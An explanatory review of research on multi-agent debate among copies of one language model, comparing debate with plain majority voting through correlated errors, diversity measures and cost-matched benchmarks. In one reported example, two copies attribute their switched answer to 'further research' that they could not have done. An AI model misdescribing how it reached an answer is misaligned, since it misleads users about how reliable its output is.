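# Does Debate Among Copies of One Language Model Add Real Perspectives?

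## What debate among copies is and what would count as a new perspective

Multi-agent debate combines several runs of a language model, called agents, to produce one answer. Each agent answers the same question on its own, then receives the other agents' answers and writes a revised one. After one or more rounds of revision, a vote usually decides the final answer. The agents working on one question form a panel. Often all the agents on a panel are copies, meaning that they come from the same model. Copies share the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) and differ only in random sampling or in their prompts.

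Researchers have published many variants of multi-agent debate since 2023. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) reports that researchers mostly attribute the gains to the multiple perspectives agents can take and the feedback they can give each other. He acknowledges that both are much harder to measure than computing power. Copies of one model have the same training and information, so it is not obvious where a second perspective would come from.

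### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *k* has score $l_k$, its probability, in the notation of *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), is

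$$\Pr(k) = \frac{e^{l_k/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/\tau}}$$

where τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives the favourite 87 percent, and raising it to 2 cuts the favourite to 51. The ranking never changes, only how often the less likely tokens get their turn.

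At a temperature of zero, the software in practice always picks the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it produces the same text every time. At any higher temperature, the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different draw near the start can lead to a different method of solution, such as an equation in one run and step-by-step counting in the next.

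All this variety comes from one set of probabilities, so running a second copy is like rolling the same die again.

### Counting the answers without any exchange

The simplest way to use several copies is to count their answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering and sampled 40 solutions to each question, with no copy seeing another's work. They then discarded the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. They named this plain vote self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5 percent right with greedy decoding and 74.4 percent with the vote.

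The method relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. When the faulty ones reach the same wrong answer instead, the vote returns it. The method also needs answers that a program can match and count, so it doesn't work for biographies or essays.

### The debate procedure

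Debate adds an exchange after the first answers and before the vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in May 2023, introduced the version that most later work builds on.

1. Every copy receives the same question in the same words and answers alone.
2. A program pastes the other copies' full replies, reasoning included, into each copy's conversation, underneath that copy's own earlier answer.
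3. A prompt asks each copy for an updated answer that uses the other solutions as additional information or advice. All copies revise at once, each working from the previous round. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat.
4. The most frequent answer in the last round becomes the panel's answer.

Papers count the rounds differently. In the code that Du and colleagues released, the independent first answers are round one, so three agents and two rounds means three first answers plus three revisions, or six calls to the model. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, start counting after the first answers. On their count a plain vote is simply a debate with zero rounds. If $y_{i,t}$ is agent *i*'s answer after *t* rounds of exchange and $\mathcal{V}$ picks the most frequent answer, then

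$$y_0 = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,0},\dots,y_{N,0}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_T = \mathcal{V}(y_{1,T},\dots,y_{N,T})$$

are the results of the vote and of the debate. The voting rule is the same in both, and only the exchange separates them.

In a made-up example of how debate works, three copies have to calculate 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which equals 246.

| Copy | First answer | Slip | Revised answer |
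|---|---|---|---|
| A | 246 | none | 246 |
| B | 408 | adds the last product instead of subtracting it | 246 |
| C | 236 | takes 15 × 21 to be 305 | 246 |

A plain vote on the first answers gives a three-way tie. The released code breaks ties by choosing the answer listed first, so the result would depend on the order of the copies. After the exchange, B has found its sign error, C has redone its multiplication, and every copy answers 246.

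Suppose B had made the same mistake as C. The first answers are then 246, 236 and 236, and the plain vote gives 236. In the second round, A receives two worked solutions that both reach 236 instead of its own 246. The panel could end up unanimously wrong, if A switches to 236, or unanimously right, if B and C check the multiplication against A's and correct their answers. The procedure itself doesn't determine which happens.

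### The original hope and the first results

Du and colleagues hoped that debate would correct errors. They compare it to a student who solves an exam problem in two ways, gets two results, and rechecks the assumptions behind each until the results agree. They also give examples of debates in which every copy started with a wrong answer but the panel ended with the right one. A vote on those first answers could not have produced the right answer, because it can only select one that some copy has already given.

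The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023, with three copies and two rounds. The comparison was fairer than many later ones because the debate and a plain vote among six copies each used six calls. The results below show the percentage of correct answers on one hundred questions per task.

| Task | One copy | Vote of six | Debate of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
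| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 63.9 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

Debate scored highest in every row, though its margins on GSM8K and MMLU are small, about the size of the standard error on either score. But when Du and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on two more samples of questions, debate again scored higher than the vote, by five and eight points.

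The results also depended on what the copies exchanged. When the copies saw only one another's final answers, without the reasoning, the debate's score on MMLU fell from 71.1 to 63.0, below the plain vote. On GSM8K it fell to 81.6, level with the vote. For this model on these questions, the benefit seems to have come from seeing the worked solutions rather than from learning how many other copies agreed, which would be expected if the copies were correcting one another.

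The appendix also includes failures. In one, two copies had to find how many toys an hour a fifth factory worker makes. The correct answer is 18. They first answered 2 and 22. In the second round, one reached 18 and the other 7. In the third, both divided 18 by 5, though nothing in the problem called for it, and agreed on 3.6.

### Debate with assigned sides

"Debate" also refers to a different procedure, in which two agents argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to check the work of powerful AI systems, and later experiments have tried it with human and machine judges.

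The two procedures differ in the source and purpose of the disagreement. With assigned sides, each agent defends the position it was given, and the argument is meant to inform a judge who may know less than the debaters. In the cooperative procedure, copies disagree only if their samples happened to differ, they are free to switch positions, and the panel itself produces the answer. Evidence that opposed advocates help a judge therefore does not show that copies improve by reading each other's answers, or vice versa. Hybrid designs, such as a 2023 one by Liang and colleagues with an affirmative agent, a negative agent and a moderator, raise the question of whether the argument informs a judge or improves the agents' own answers.

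### Three tests of a new perspective

"Perspective" is a vague word, so the claim that copies of a model supply several perspectives needs a measurable definition of it. Three questions cover most of what that definition requires.

One test of whether agents add new perspectives is whether they make different errors. Suppose three agents each answer 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 78.4 percent of the questions, and at least one agent is right on 97.3 percent. The second figure is the oracle accuracy, the score of a hypothetical referee who always picks the right answer if any agent gives it. If the three agents fail on exactly the same questions, both figures stay at 70 percent, and the second and third agents add nothing. Copies of one model fall between these two cases. Their samples for any one question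 are independent draws, but from the same probabilities, so a question that misleads the model tends to mislead every copy.

Agents in a debate may differ in meaning or only in wording, and the distinction matters most where no answer key exists, as with advice, stories or plans. Raising the temperature reliably varies the words, but not necessarily the content. In one demonstration in *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs side by side, the same prompt produced a text with 48 percent lexical diversity (a measure of how varied the vocabulary is) at temperature 0 and 61 percent at temperature 2. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested how similar each model's stories were at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and the similarity changed appreciably for only one model.

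Researchers usually measure differences in meaning by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position, with similar texts placed close together. The average distance between these positions is the panel's semantic diversity. This measure is imprecise for questions with a right answer, because two solutions that end in 246 and 236 can be nearly identical as texts. Comparing errors works better for those questions.

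A debate should beat a plain vote in two comparisons. The first is with a vote on the same first answers, which isolates the effect of the exchange. The second is with a vote that uses the same number of model calls or tokens as the debate. For three copies and two rounds, the first vote has three answers and the second has six. A debate can beat the vote of three merely because it used twice as many calls, and three more independent samples might have done as well or better.

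Even when debate and voting use the same number of model calls, the comparison is only roughly fair. Du and colleagues found that debate generated 548 tokens per question on arithmetic and voting generated 564, but on MMLU debate generated about a quarter more than voting. Those counts also leave out the text that each copy in a debate had to process before revising its answer, a step that voting doesn't have.

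A debating copy also reviews its own work, which might help even without other agents. Du and colleagues tested this by having copies review only their own answers and then vote. This method scored 76.0 on arithmetic and 65.0 on MMLU, while debate scored 81.8 and 71.1, so self-review alone did not explain the gain for GPT-3.5.

A debate can pass one test and fail another. Agents may start with usefully different errors, then lose that difference when a minority that was right adopts the majority's answer. A debate may also be more accurate than the vote even though every agent works from the same few ideas.

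### Why fluent disagreement is not enough

We can't answer any of the three questions from a transcript alone, although transcripts are the most persuasive part of debate among copies. One agent objects, another concedes a point, a third offers a compromise, and it reads like a meeting of people who see the matter differently. Some disagreement is necessary, because copies that all give the same answer for the same reasons have nothing to exchange.

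If two copies give conflicting answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but they may still tend to make the same errors across questions. Each could have sampled either answer, so they might swap answers if the question were rerun. Showing that their errors differ requires comparing their answers over many questions. A disagreement may also add no new idea. A model can write a rebuttal as easily as a defence, and a copy prompted to object will find an objection whether or not there is anything to object to. Its rebuttal may rest on the same single consideration as the original answer, weighed the other way. Nor does a transcript show whether debate did better than a vote would have. A reader can see that the argument corrected a copy, but not what three more independent samples would have answered.

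Confident language doesn't help identify a new perspective either. Du and colleagues found that copies tended to give conflicting answers when the model was uncertain, yet each copy reported high confidence in its own answer when asked. In one example, one copy gave Spain as the birthplace of the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez and another gave Cuba. After reading each other's replies, both settled on Cuba and attributed the conclusion to "further research". They had no way to do research, and between its two answers each copy had received only the other's reply and a request to update.

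## How independent the copies are before they talk

Before any exchange, copies answer each question independently, but they tend to go wrong on the same questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both effects. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Estimates can be too high or too low, so independent errors would partly cancel in an average. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and split the error of copy *k* on question *j*, counted in powers of ten, into three parts:

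$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's overall tendency to guess high or low, $c_j$ is the further error that all its copies share on question *j*, and $u_{jk}$ is copy *k*'s own deviation on that question. Averaging the answers of many copies shrinks only the $u_{jk}$ part of the error.

After the average error on each question in each run was subtracted, the remaining errors of two copies on the same panel correlated at between −0.01 and 0.03, as independent draws should. Without that subtraction, the errors of two copies correlated at 0.906 across the questions. Averaging thirty copies therefore reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the copies' errors on each question had also been as likely to be too high as too low. In tests on four models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to as much as 1.0 changed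 the panels' error by at most about 1 percent.

A mistake in the answer key would also make every copy look wrong in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions for such mistakes. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 percent, so mistakes in the key explain little of the shared error.

The correlation is lower when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but still large. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed logs in which two Llama 3 models from 2024 had answered each of a set of maths problems ten thousand times. Correctness correlated at 0.41 to 0.61 across problems. Within a problem, they found a correlation of 0.0007 when they compared five separate sessions of a smaller Llama model.

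### The vote approaches the model's favourite answer

A model's modal answer is the one it gives most often over many samples. As a panel of copies grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so a plain vote settles on the modal answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) contains a short proof that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance of the vote returning the right one falls to zero as the panel grows.

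In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the right answer has a probability of 0.8 on 60 questions. On another 20, it has a probability of 0.45 and is still the most likely answer, ahead of two wrong answers at 0.35 and 0.2. On the last 20, it has a probability of 0.2, and two wrong answers have 0.6 and 0.2. If the program breaks ties at random, the expected numbers of correct answers are as follows.

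| Questions | Right answer's probability | One sample | Vote of three | Very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.80 | 48 | 53.8 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 9 | 9.8 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 61 | 66.6 | 80 |

One sample scores 61 on average, and a vote among very many samples approaches 80. The large vote gets the other 20 questions wrong, which is slightly worse than a single sample, which gets 4 of them right by luck. With ten copies, at least one gives the right answer on about 18 of those 20 questions. Oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one copy gets right, keeps rising towards 100 as the panel grows.

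*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of copies a vote needs grows roughly as one over the square of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. The first group, with a gap of 0.6, needs a handful of copies. The second has a gap of 0.1 and needs on the order of a hundred, which is why a vote among three copies barely helps there.

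Adding votes can also lower the total score. Suppose a model answers a hundred yes-or-no questions and is right 85% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the other half. One sample scores 65 on average and a majority vote of five scores 69, because accuracy rises on the easy half faster than it falls on the hard half. With a very large vote, the score drops to 50 because the majority is wrong on nearly all the hard questions. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing in 2024 how a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce such reversals.

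Real models show the same plateau. In one of the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 500 competition maths problems 256 times each. A single sample was right about 27 percent of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45 percent by about 64 samples and hardly changed after that, although at least one of the 256 samples was right on 88 percent of the problems. On the easier GSM8K problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy was 77 percent with one sample and 87 percent with the vote. Ten thousand samples included a right answer to essentially every problem, but the vote was still wrong on about one in eight.

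The 1B model's log also supports the hypothesis behind self-consistency, that samples with faulty reasoning tend to reach different answers. The model gave the right answer a probability above one half on only 20 percent of the problems. More than half of the problems the vote got right were ones where most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another.

### The effective number of voters

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on the overlap between copies. Interviewing four people from one household teaches a pollster less than interviewing four strangers, because members of a household tend to resemble each other. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much less. Applied to a panel of *N* agents whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, his formula gives

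$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, sixteen agents count as 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9, independent agents. Adding more agents cannot raise this number above 1/*r*, which is 2 here. At the correlation of 0.906 in the Fermi experiment, thirty copies count as about 1.1.

Every sample for the hundred questions above is an independent draw, so the correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder for the model than others. Here *r* equals the variance of the success rates across questions, 0.0604, divided by *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the average success rate of 0.61. That comes to about 0.25, so sixteen copies count as 3.3.

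The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it applies well to numerical estimates or to measuring a model's overall score on a test. It doesn't determine whether the most frequent answer is right. Suppose that on every question a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. No question is harder than any other, so *r* is zero and sixteen copies count as sixteen voters, but a large vote would still be wrong on every question.

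If the wrong answers to the last 20 questions in the example were scattered, each with a probability of at most 0.1, the right answer would be the most common at 0.2, and a very large vote would get close to 100 questions right instead of 80. The correlation would still be 0.25, because it depends only on whether each copy was right, not on which wrong answer it gave.

A low correlation does not prove that the agents bring different knowledge. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that the correlation also falls when an agent answers more erratically, even though the error the copies share stays the same. They count a change to a panel as reducing the shared error only if that error falls and the panel's answers improve.

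### Measuring what each copy adds

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, start from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows only that the answer is one of four equally likely options has two bits of uncertainty. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the right answer *Y* for someone who has only the question *X*, and let $Z_{1:n}$ be everything the agents write in *n* calls. Their first result is

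$$I(Z_{1:n};Y\mid X) \le H(Y\mid X)$$

The left side is the information the transcript provides about the answer, which cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the answer. This bound holds for every panel, whether it votes or debates and whichever models are on it, so it doesn't by itself put copies at a disadvantage.

Their disadvantage lies in how slowly they approach the bound. If the agents' outputs are independent once the question and the right answer are fixed, output number *i* adds

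$$I(Z_i;Y\mid X) - I(Z_i;Z_{<i}\mid X)$$

where $Z_{<i}$ stands for the earlier outputs. The first term is the information that the output would provide on its own, and the second is its overlap with what came before. Copies have a large overlap, so the later ones add little.

Yang and colleagues describe the whole panel by its number of effective channels, *K*, meaning sources of evidence that do not repeat one another. Sixteen copies that all reason alike count as about one channel. Yang and colleagues assume that the evidence needed for the answer comes in independent pieces and that every channel has the same chance, α, of revealing each piece. The expected remaining uncertainty is then at most $(1-\alpha)^K H(Y\mid X)$. If α is 0.5, one channel leaves at most half of the initial uncertainty, two leave at most a quarter, and three leave at most an eighth.

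Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are idealized. One that matters especially for copies is that a channel can fail to provide information but never provides misleading information. The model therefore cannot represent the last 20 questions in the example, where the favourite answer is wrong and each new copy adds another vote for it.

Calculating the true *K* requires knowing the right answer, which a user doesn't have. *K\** is an estimate of *K* based on the texts alone.

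1. They compute an embedding of each agent's full output, reasoning included, and scale it to length one.
2. They calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. The results form an *n* × *n* matrix.
3. They divide the matrix by *n* and find its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and measure how the outputs are spread over separate directions.
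4. They take the entropy of the eigenvalues and raise 2 to that power:

$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}$$

For two outputs with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and *K\** is about 1.22. *K\** is 1 for identical outputs and 2 for outputs at right angles.

Yang and colleagues tested panels of two to sixteen agents using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small open models from 2023 and 2024. On ARC, a set of school science questions, panels of copies with identical prompts had an average *K\** of about 1.2, so by this measure their reasoning was close to a single line of thought. Across all seven test sets, *K\** correlated with accuracy at about 0.4, so it partly predicts accuracy but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

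They also computed $K^*$ separately for outputs that reached the right answer ($K^*_c$) and outputs that reached a wrong one ($K^*_w$). The most accurate panels tended to have more variety among their right outputs than among their wrong ones. In a regression, the number of agents and the type of panel explained 6 percent of the variation in accuracy. Adding $K^*$ raised that to 21 percent, and adding $K^*_c$ instead raised it to 39 percent. Adding $K^*_w$ as well made almost no difference.

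They conclude that variety among correct lines of reasoning drives accuracy. That may well be so, but part of the relationship could be built into the measure, because $K^*$ can never exceed the number of texts that go into it, and a more accurate panel has more right answers to measure. $K^*_c$ also requires an answer key, so it can explain a result afterwards but can't help a user who doesn't know which copies are right.

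Yang and colleagues warn that *K\** measures semantic diversity rather than diversity in task-relevant information. Outputs can discuss different things and still rest on the same mistake. The paper's results on ARC may reflect this problem, since giving copies different personas raised *K\** more than mixing model families did, but mixing families raised accuracy more. Yang and colleagues also found *K\** a weaker guide on factual questions than on reasoning questions.

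### When every copy agrees

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from the observation that if two experts give different answers on a test, they cannot both have a perfect score. Anyone can work that out without the answer key. If the experts agree on every answer, their scores must be the same, but could be anything from zero to perfect. A unanimous vote among copies therefore doesn't reveal whether they know the answer or share a misconception.

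*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often unanimous answers are wrong by having Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, answer medical exam questions eight times each. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all eight first answers agreed on 746 questions (59 percent), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4 percent) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level set, all eight agreed on 29 percent of the questions, and 79 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. A user who saw only the 8–0 vote could not have told that it was good evidence on MedQA but misleading on MedXpertQA.

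Larger models also have this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Disagreement between samples could therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

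Newer commercial models also repeat their mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. The researchers asked each question in its original form and in sets of three variants, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. About 91 percent of the answers to the original questions were right. Of the wrong answers, 60 percent were highly consistent across the variants, and in more than three quarters of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

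Their counts also show that consistent answers are more often correct. About 6 percent of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34 percent of the inconsistent ones. But because most answers are consistent, most of the errors are too, and asking again won't remove them.

Copies that already agree have little to exchange in a debate, and telling them to be sceptical may not help. When Wang, Wang and Yang told the eight copies to play devil's advocate but gave them no new material, none of the 746 unanimous votes on MedQA changed. They then had the system search a medical library for evidence against the agreed answer and show it to the copies. Across three test sets, this overturned 14 to 27 percent of the wrong unanimous votes and 3 to 6 percent of the right ones.

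A hospital or company that runs a panel of copies of one model without an answer key can't tell from unanimous votes whether the copies have different blind spots or the same one. It may find out only after someone has acted on a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomized trial in which erroneous suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The doctors had been trained in AI literacy and could choose whether to consult the model.

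## How much of the gain a plain vote reproduces

Du and colleagues found that debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored four to nine points higher than a plain vote. In 2025, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and more benchmarks and found that the vote scored higher.

One panel consisted of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the other of five copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small open models from 2024. The seven benchmarks were a set of arithmetic problems, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and HH-RLHF (choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts). Each benchmark contributed 100 to 300 questions.

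The copies debated in one of three patterns. In a decentralized debate, every copy reads every other copy's latest reply. In a sparse debate, each copy reads only some of the others' replies. In a centralized debate, one agent reads all the replies and writes the update. Each pattern ran for two, three or five rounds after the first answers, giving nine debate settings per model. The plain vote took five model calls per question, while a decentralized debate took fifteen for two rounds and thirty for five.

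Averaged over the seven benchmarks, one copy of Qwen got 72.0 percent right, the best debate setting 73.8 percent and the vote 76.9 percent. For Llama the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. On these averages, the vote reproduces all of the gain from debate and exceeds it. The comparison slightly favours debate, because it uses the best of each model's nine debate settings, picked after the scores were known. Across both models, half of the eighteen settings scored below a single copy, including all six centralized ones. Longer decentralized debates also did worse than short ones, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8 at two rounds to 70.5 at five, and Llama's from 69.3 to 67.6.

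### Where the vote's lead comes from

Averaging hides a large difference between maths and everything else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one copy, a two-round decentralized debate and the vote.

| Benchmark | Qwen: one copy | Debate | Vote | Llama: one copy | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
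| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |

The vote beats debate in seven of the fourteen comparisons, loses in six, and ties in one. But when debate wins, it always leads by less than three points, while the vote leads by 23 points on arithmetic with Qwen.

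Without the arithmetic problems, Qwen's best debate averages 73.4 percent and its vote 73.2, while Llama's vote still leads its best debate by 69.7 to 67.4. With GSM8K also removed, Qwen's debate and Llama's vote each lead by a little over one point. Differences of that size on so few questions could easily be chance. Debate's two wins on HH-RLHF are also weak evidence, because guessing between two texts would score 50 percent and no method got far from that.

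The Qwen comparison is also not precise to the decimal place, because Choi and colleagues report two different scores for the same debate on formal logic, 55.6 in one table and 52.4 in another. With the lower score, Qwen's debate average excluding arithmetic drops to 72.9, which is still about the same as the vote's.

The vote was clearly better at maths for both models, and the two methods were close outside maths. This is a weaker result for the vote than the headline averages, but it still counts against debate, which used three times as many calls.

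### Whether the program could read the answers

Qwen's arithmetic accuracy fell from 81 percent for one copy to 76 percent for a panel of five copies after two rounds of debate. Copies with wrong answers could have persuaded copies with right ones, but a fault in the scoring could also have caused the drop. Each reply was limited to 512 tokens and had to end with the final answer in curly brackets, so a copy that spent too long discussing the other solutions would have run out of space before it gave an answer. It is unclear whether this happened often enough to matter.

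The results for a larger model give some reason to suspect the scoring. On GSM8K, a single copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 75.7 percent, while the 7B model scored 87.1. A model more than four times the size should not be worse at school maths, so many of its answers may have been right but in a form the scoring program could not read. With several copies of the larger model, the best debate scored 94.0 percent and the vote 94.3. If unreadable answers explain the low single-copy score, much of the gain of more than eighteen points came from having other copies whose answers the program could read. On HellaSwag, one copy scored 86.2 percent, and the best debate and the vote both scored 86.7.

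Choi and colleagues show how much the method of extracting answers can affect scores. They scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K a second time, with the older rules Du and colleagues had used to extract answers from free text.

| Scoring method | One copy | Debate of two rounds | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a fixed format | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Older rules for free text | 66.2 | 75.3 | 67.0 |

Under the older rules, the ranking reverses and the vote scores less than one point above a single copy. That small difference would make sense if the program kept failing on the same questions no matter which copy answered. Debate may have been affected less because copies that read each other's replies also start to state their answers in the same way. If so, part of debate's measured gain would come from formatting.

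This casts some doubt on Du and colleagues' GPT-3.5 results but doesn't overturn them, because GPT-3.5 may have written its answers in a format that the older rules could parse.

### GPT-4 and summaries

The same paper includes a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks. After one round of debate, the agents scored 98.7 percent on arithmetic, compared with 99.7 percent for the vote. Debate led by 87.9 to 87.2 on CommonsenseQA, the two tied at 90.8 on HellaSwag, and the vote led by 56.1 to 55.8 on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on arithmetic, so the two methods would be expected to score about the same there whether or not debate helps.

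A plain vote doesn't work for summaries, so Choi and colleagues took the best agent's summary at each stage and measured its word overlap with a reference summary, using a score called ROUGE. After three rounds of debate, the best summary's score rose from 0.276 to 0.283 on one version of ROUGE and fell from 0.187 to 0.185 on another. Debate did little for word overlap in this test, which covered only thirty news articles. The test didn't measure whether the summaries became more accurate or made better choices about what to include.

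### Why debate looked better against weak opponents

Many papers reported gains from debate despite the thin evidence that it beats voting, and their choice of baseline explains much of this. Five copies that each answer once and then debate for two rounds produce fifteen replies. If their result is compared with a single reply from one copy, any benefit from the extra samples counts as a benefit of debate.

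*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposal for comparing such systems at equal cost, uses Choi and colleagues' results to separate the effect of voting from the effect of the exchange between copies. Over the fourteen combinations of model and benchmark, one copy averaged 67.0 percent, a vote of five averaged 74.7, and a decentralized debate of two rounds averaged 71.5. Debate therefore scored 4.5 points higher than a single copy, but the vote alone added 7.6 points and the exchange then lowered the score by 3.1 (the last two figures differ slightly from the averages because of rounding).

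Two methods that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of tokens and time, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a different condition for each conclusion. A tester can conclude that debate has no advantage after finding a method without exchange that does at least as well and uses no more of the resources being compared. To credit debate with an advantage, the tester has to show that it beats a method that used at least as much of those resources.

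Choi and colleagues' vote easily passes the first test, because the debate also had to generate the five answers the vote used. The GPT-3.5 result is harder to classify, because the vote used as many model calls as the debate but did not process as much input text.

That reading can be expensive. Suppose the question and its instructions take *c* tokens and a typical reply takes ℓ tokens, so one independent sample costs *c* + ℓ. A panel of *K* copies answers in *T* rounds, this time counting the first answers as round one. It makes *KT* calls, and in every round after the first, each copy also reads *K* − 1 replies. The number of independent samples that would use the same number of tokens is

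$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

With a 100-token question and 300-token replies, *r* is 0.75. Three copies that answer once and revise once make only six calls but use as many tokens as 10.5 independent samples. Five copies that revise twice use as many tokens as 45 samples. The formula doesn't count the tokens each copy reads when it rereads its own previous answer, and it weights tokens read and written equally, although reading is usually cheaper.

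By this measure, Choi and colleagues gave the vote about a ninth of the debate's budget. Forty-five votes would not necessarily have done better than five, because when the model's most common answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. But a budget is only an upper limit, so someone who knows from earlier tests that five votes work best can stop at five.

### What happens when the opponent improves

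Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies of 516 multi-agent configurations. Some of these systems divide up tasks or use tools instead of debating, so the totals aren't limited to debate among copies.

The multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer in 123 comparisons where the study also reported a baseline built from several samples. In 53 of them, it no longer won against that stronger baseline. The baseline of several samples beat the single answer in 64 of 72 cases, by an average of 3.6 points. Multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than baselines with several samples or a matched budget. Eight of the study averages in those categories favored the baseline. One study, which the audit placed in a separate category, favored the multi-agent system on average.

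The audit is a preprint whose single author decided how to classify each study's comparisons, but its main point doesn't depend much on those decisions. *PACE* cites another audit, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which multi-agent systems averaged 0.7 points behind a single greedy answer and 4.1 points behind a vote of five.

In the three broad benchmark comparisons in *PACE*, debate systems beat the multi-sample baseline only 17 to 21 percent of the time. One of the three tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. The methods didn't reliably beat either self-consistency or step-by-step prompting of a single copy, even when they used more computation.

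Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a direct test with an open model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Debate scored 1.5 points below self-consistency at equal tokens. This gap is much smaller than the one with Qwen on arithmetic, and about what one would expect from the non-maths benchmarks above.

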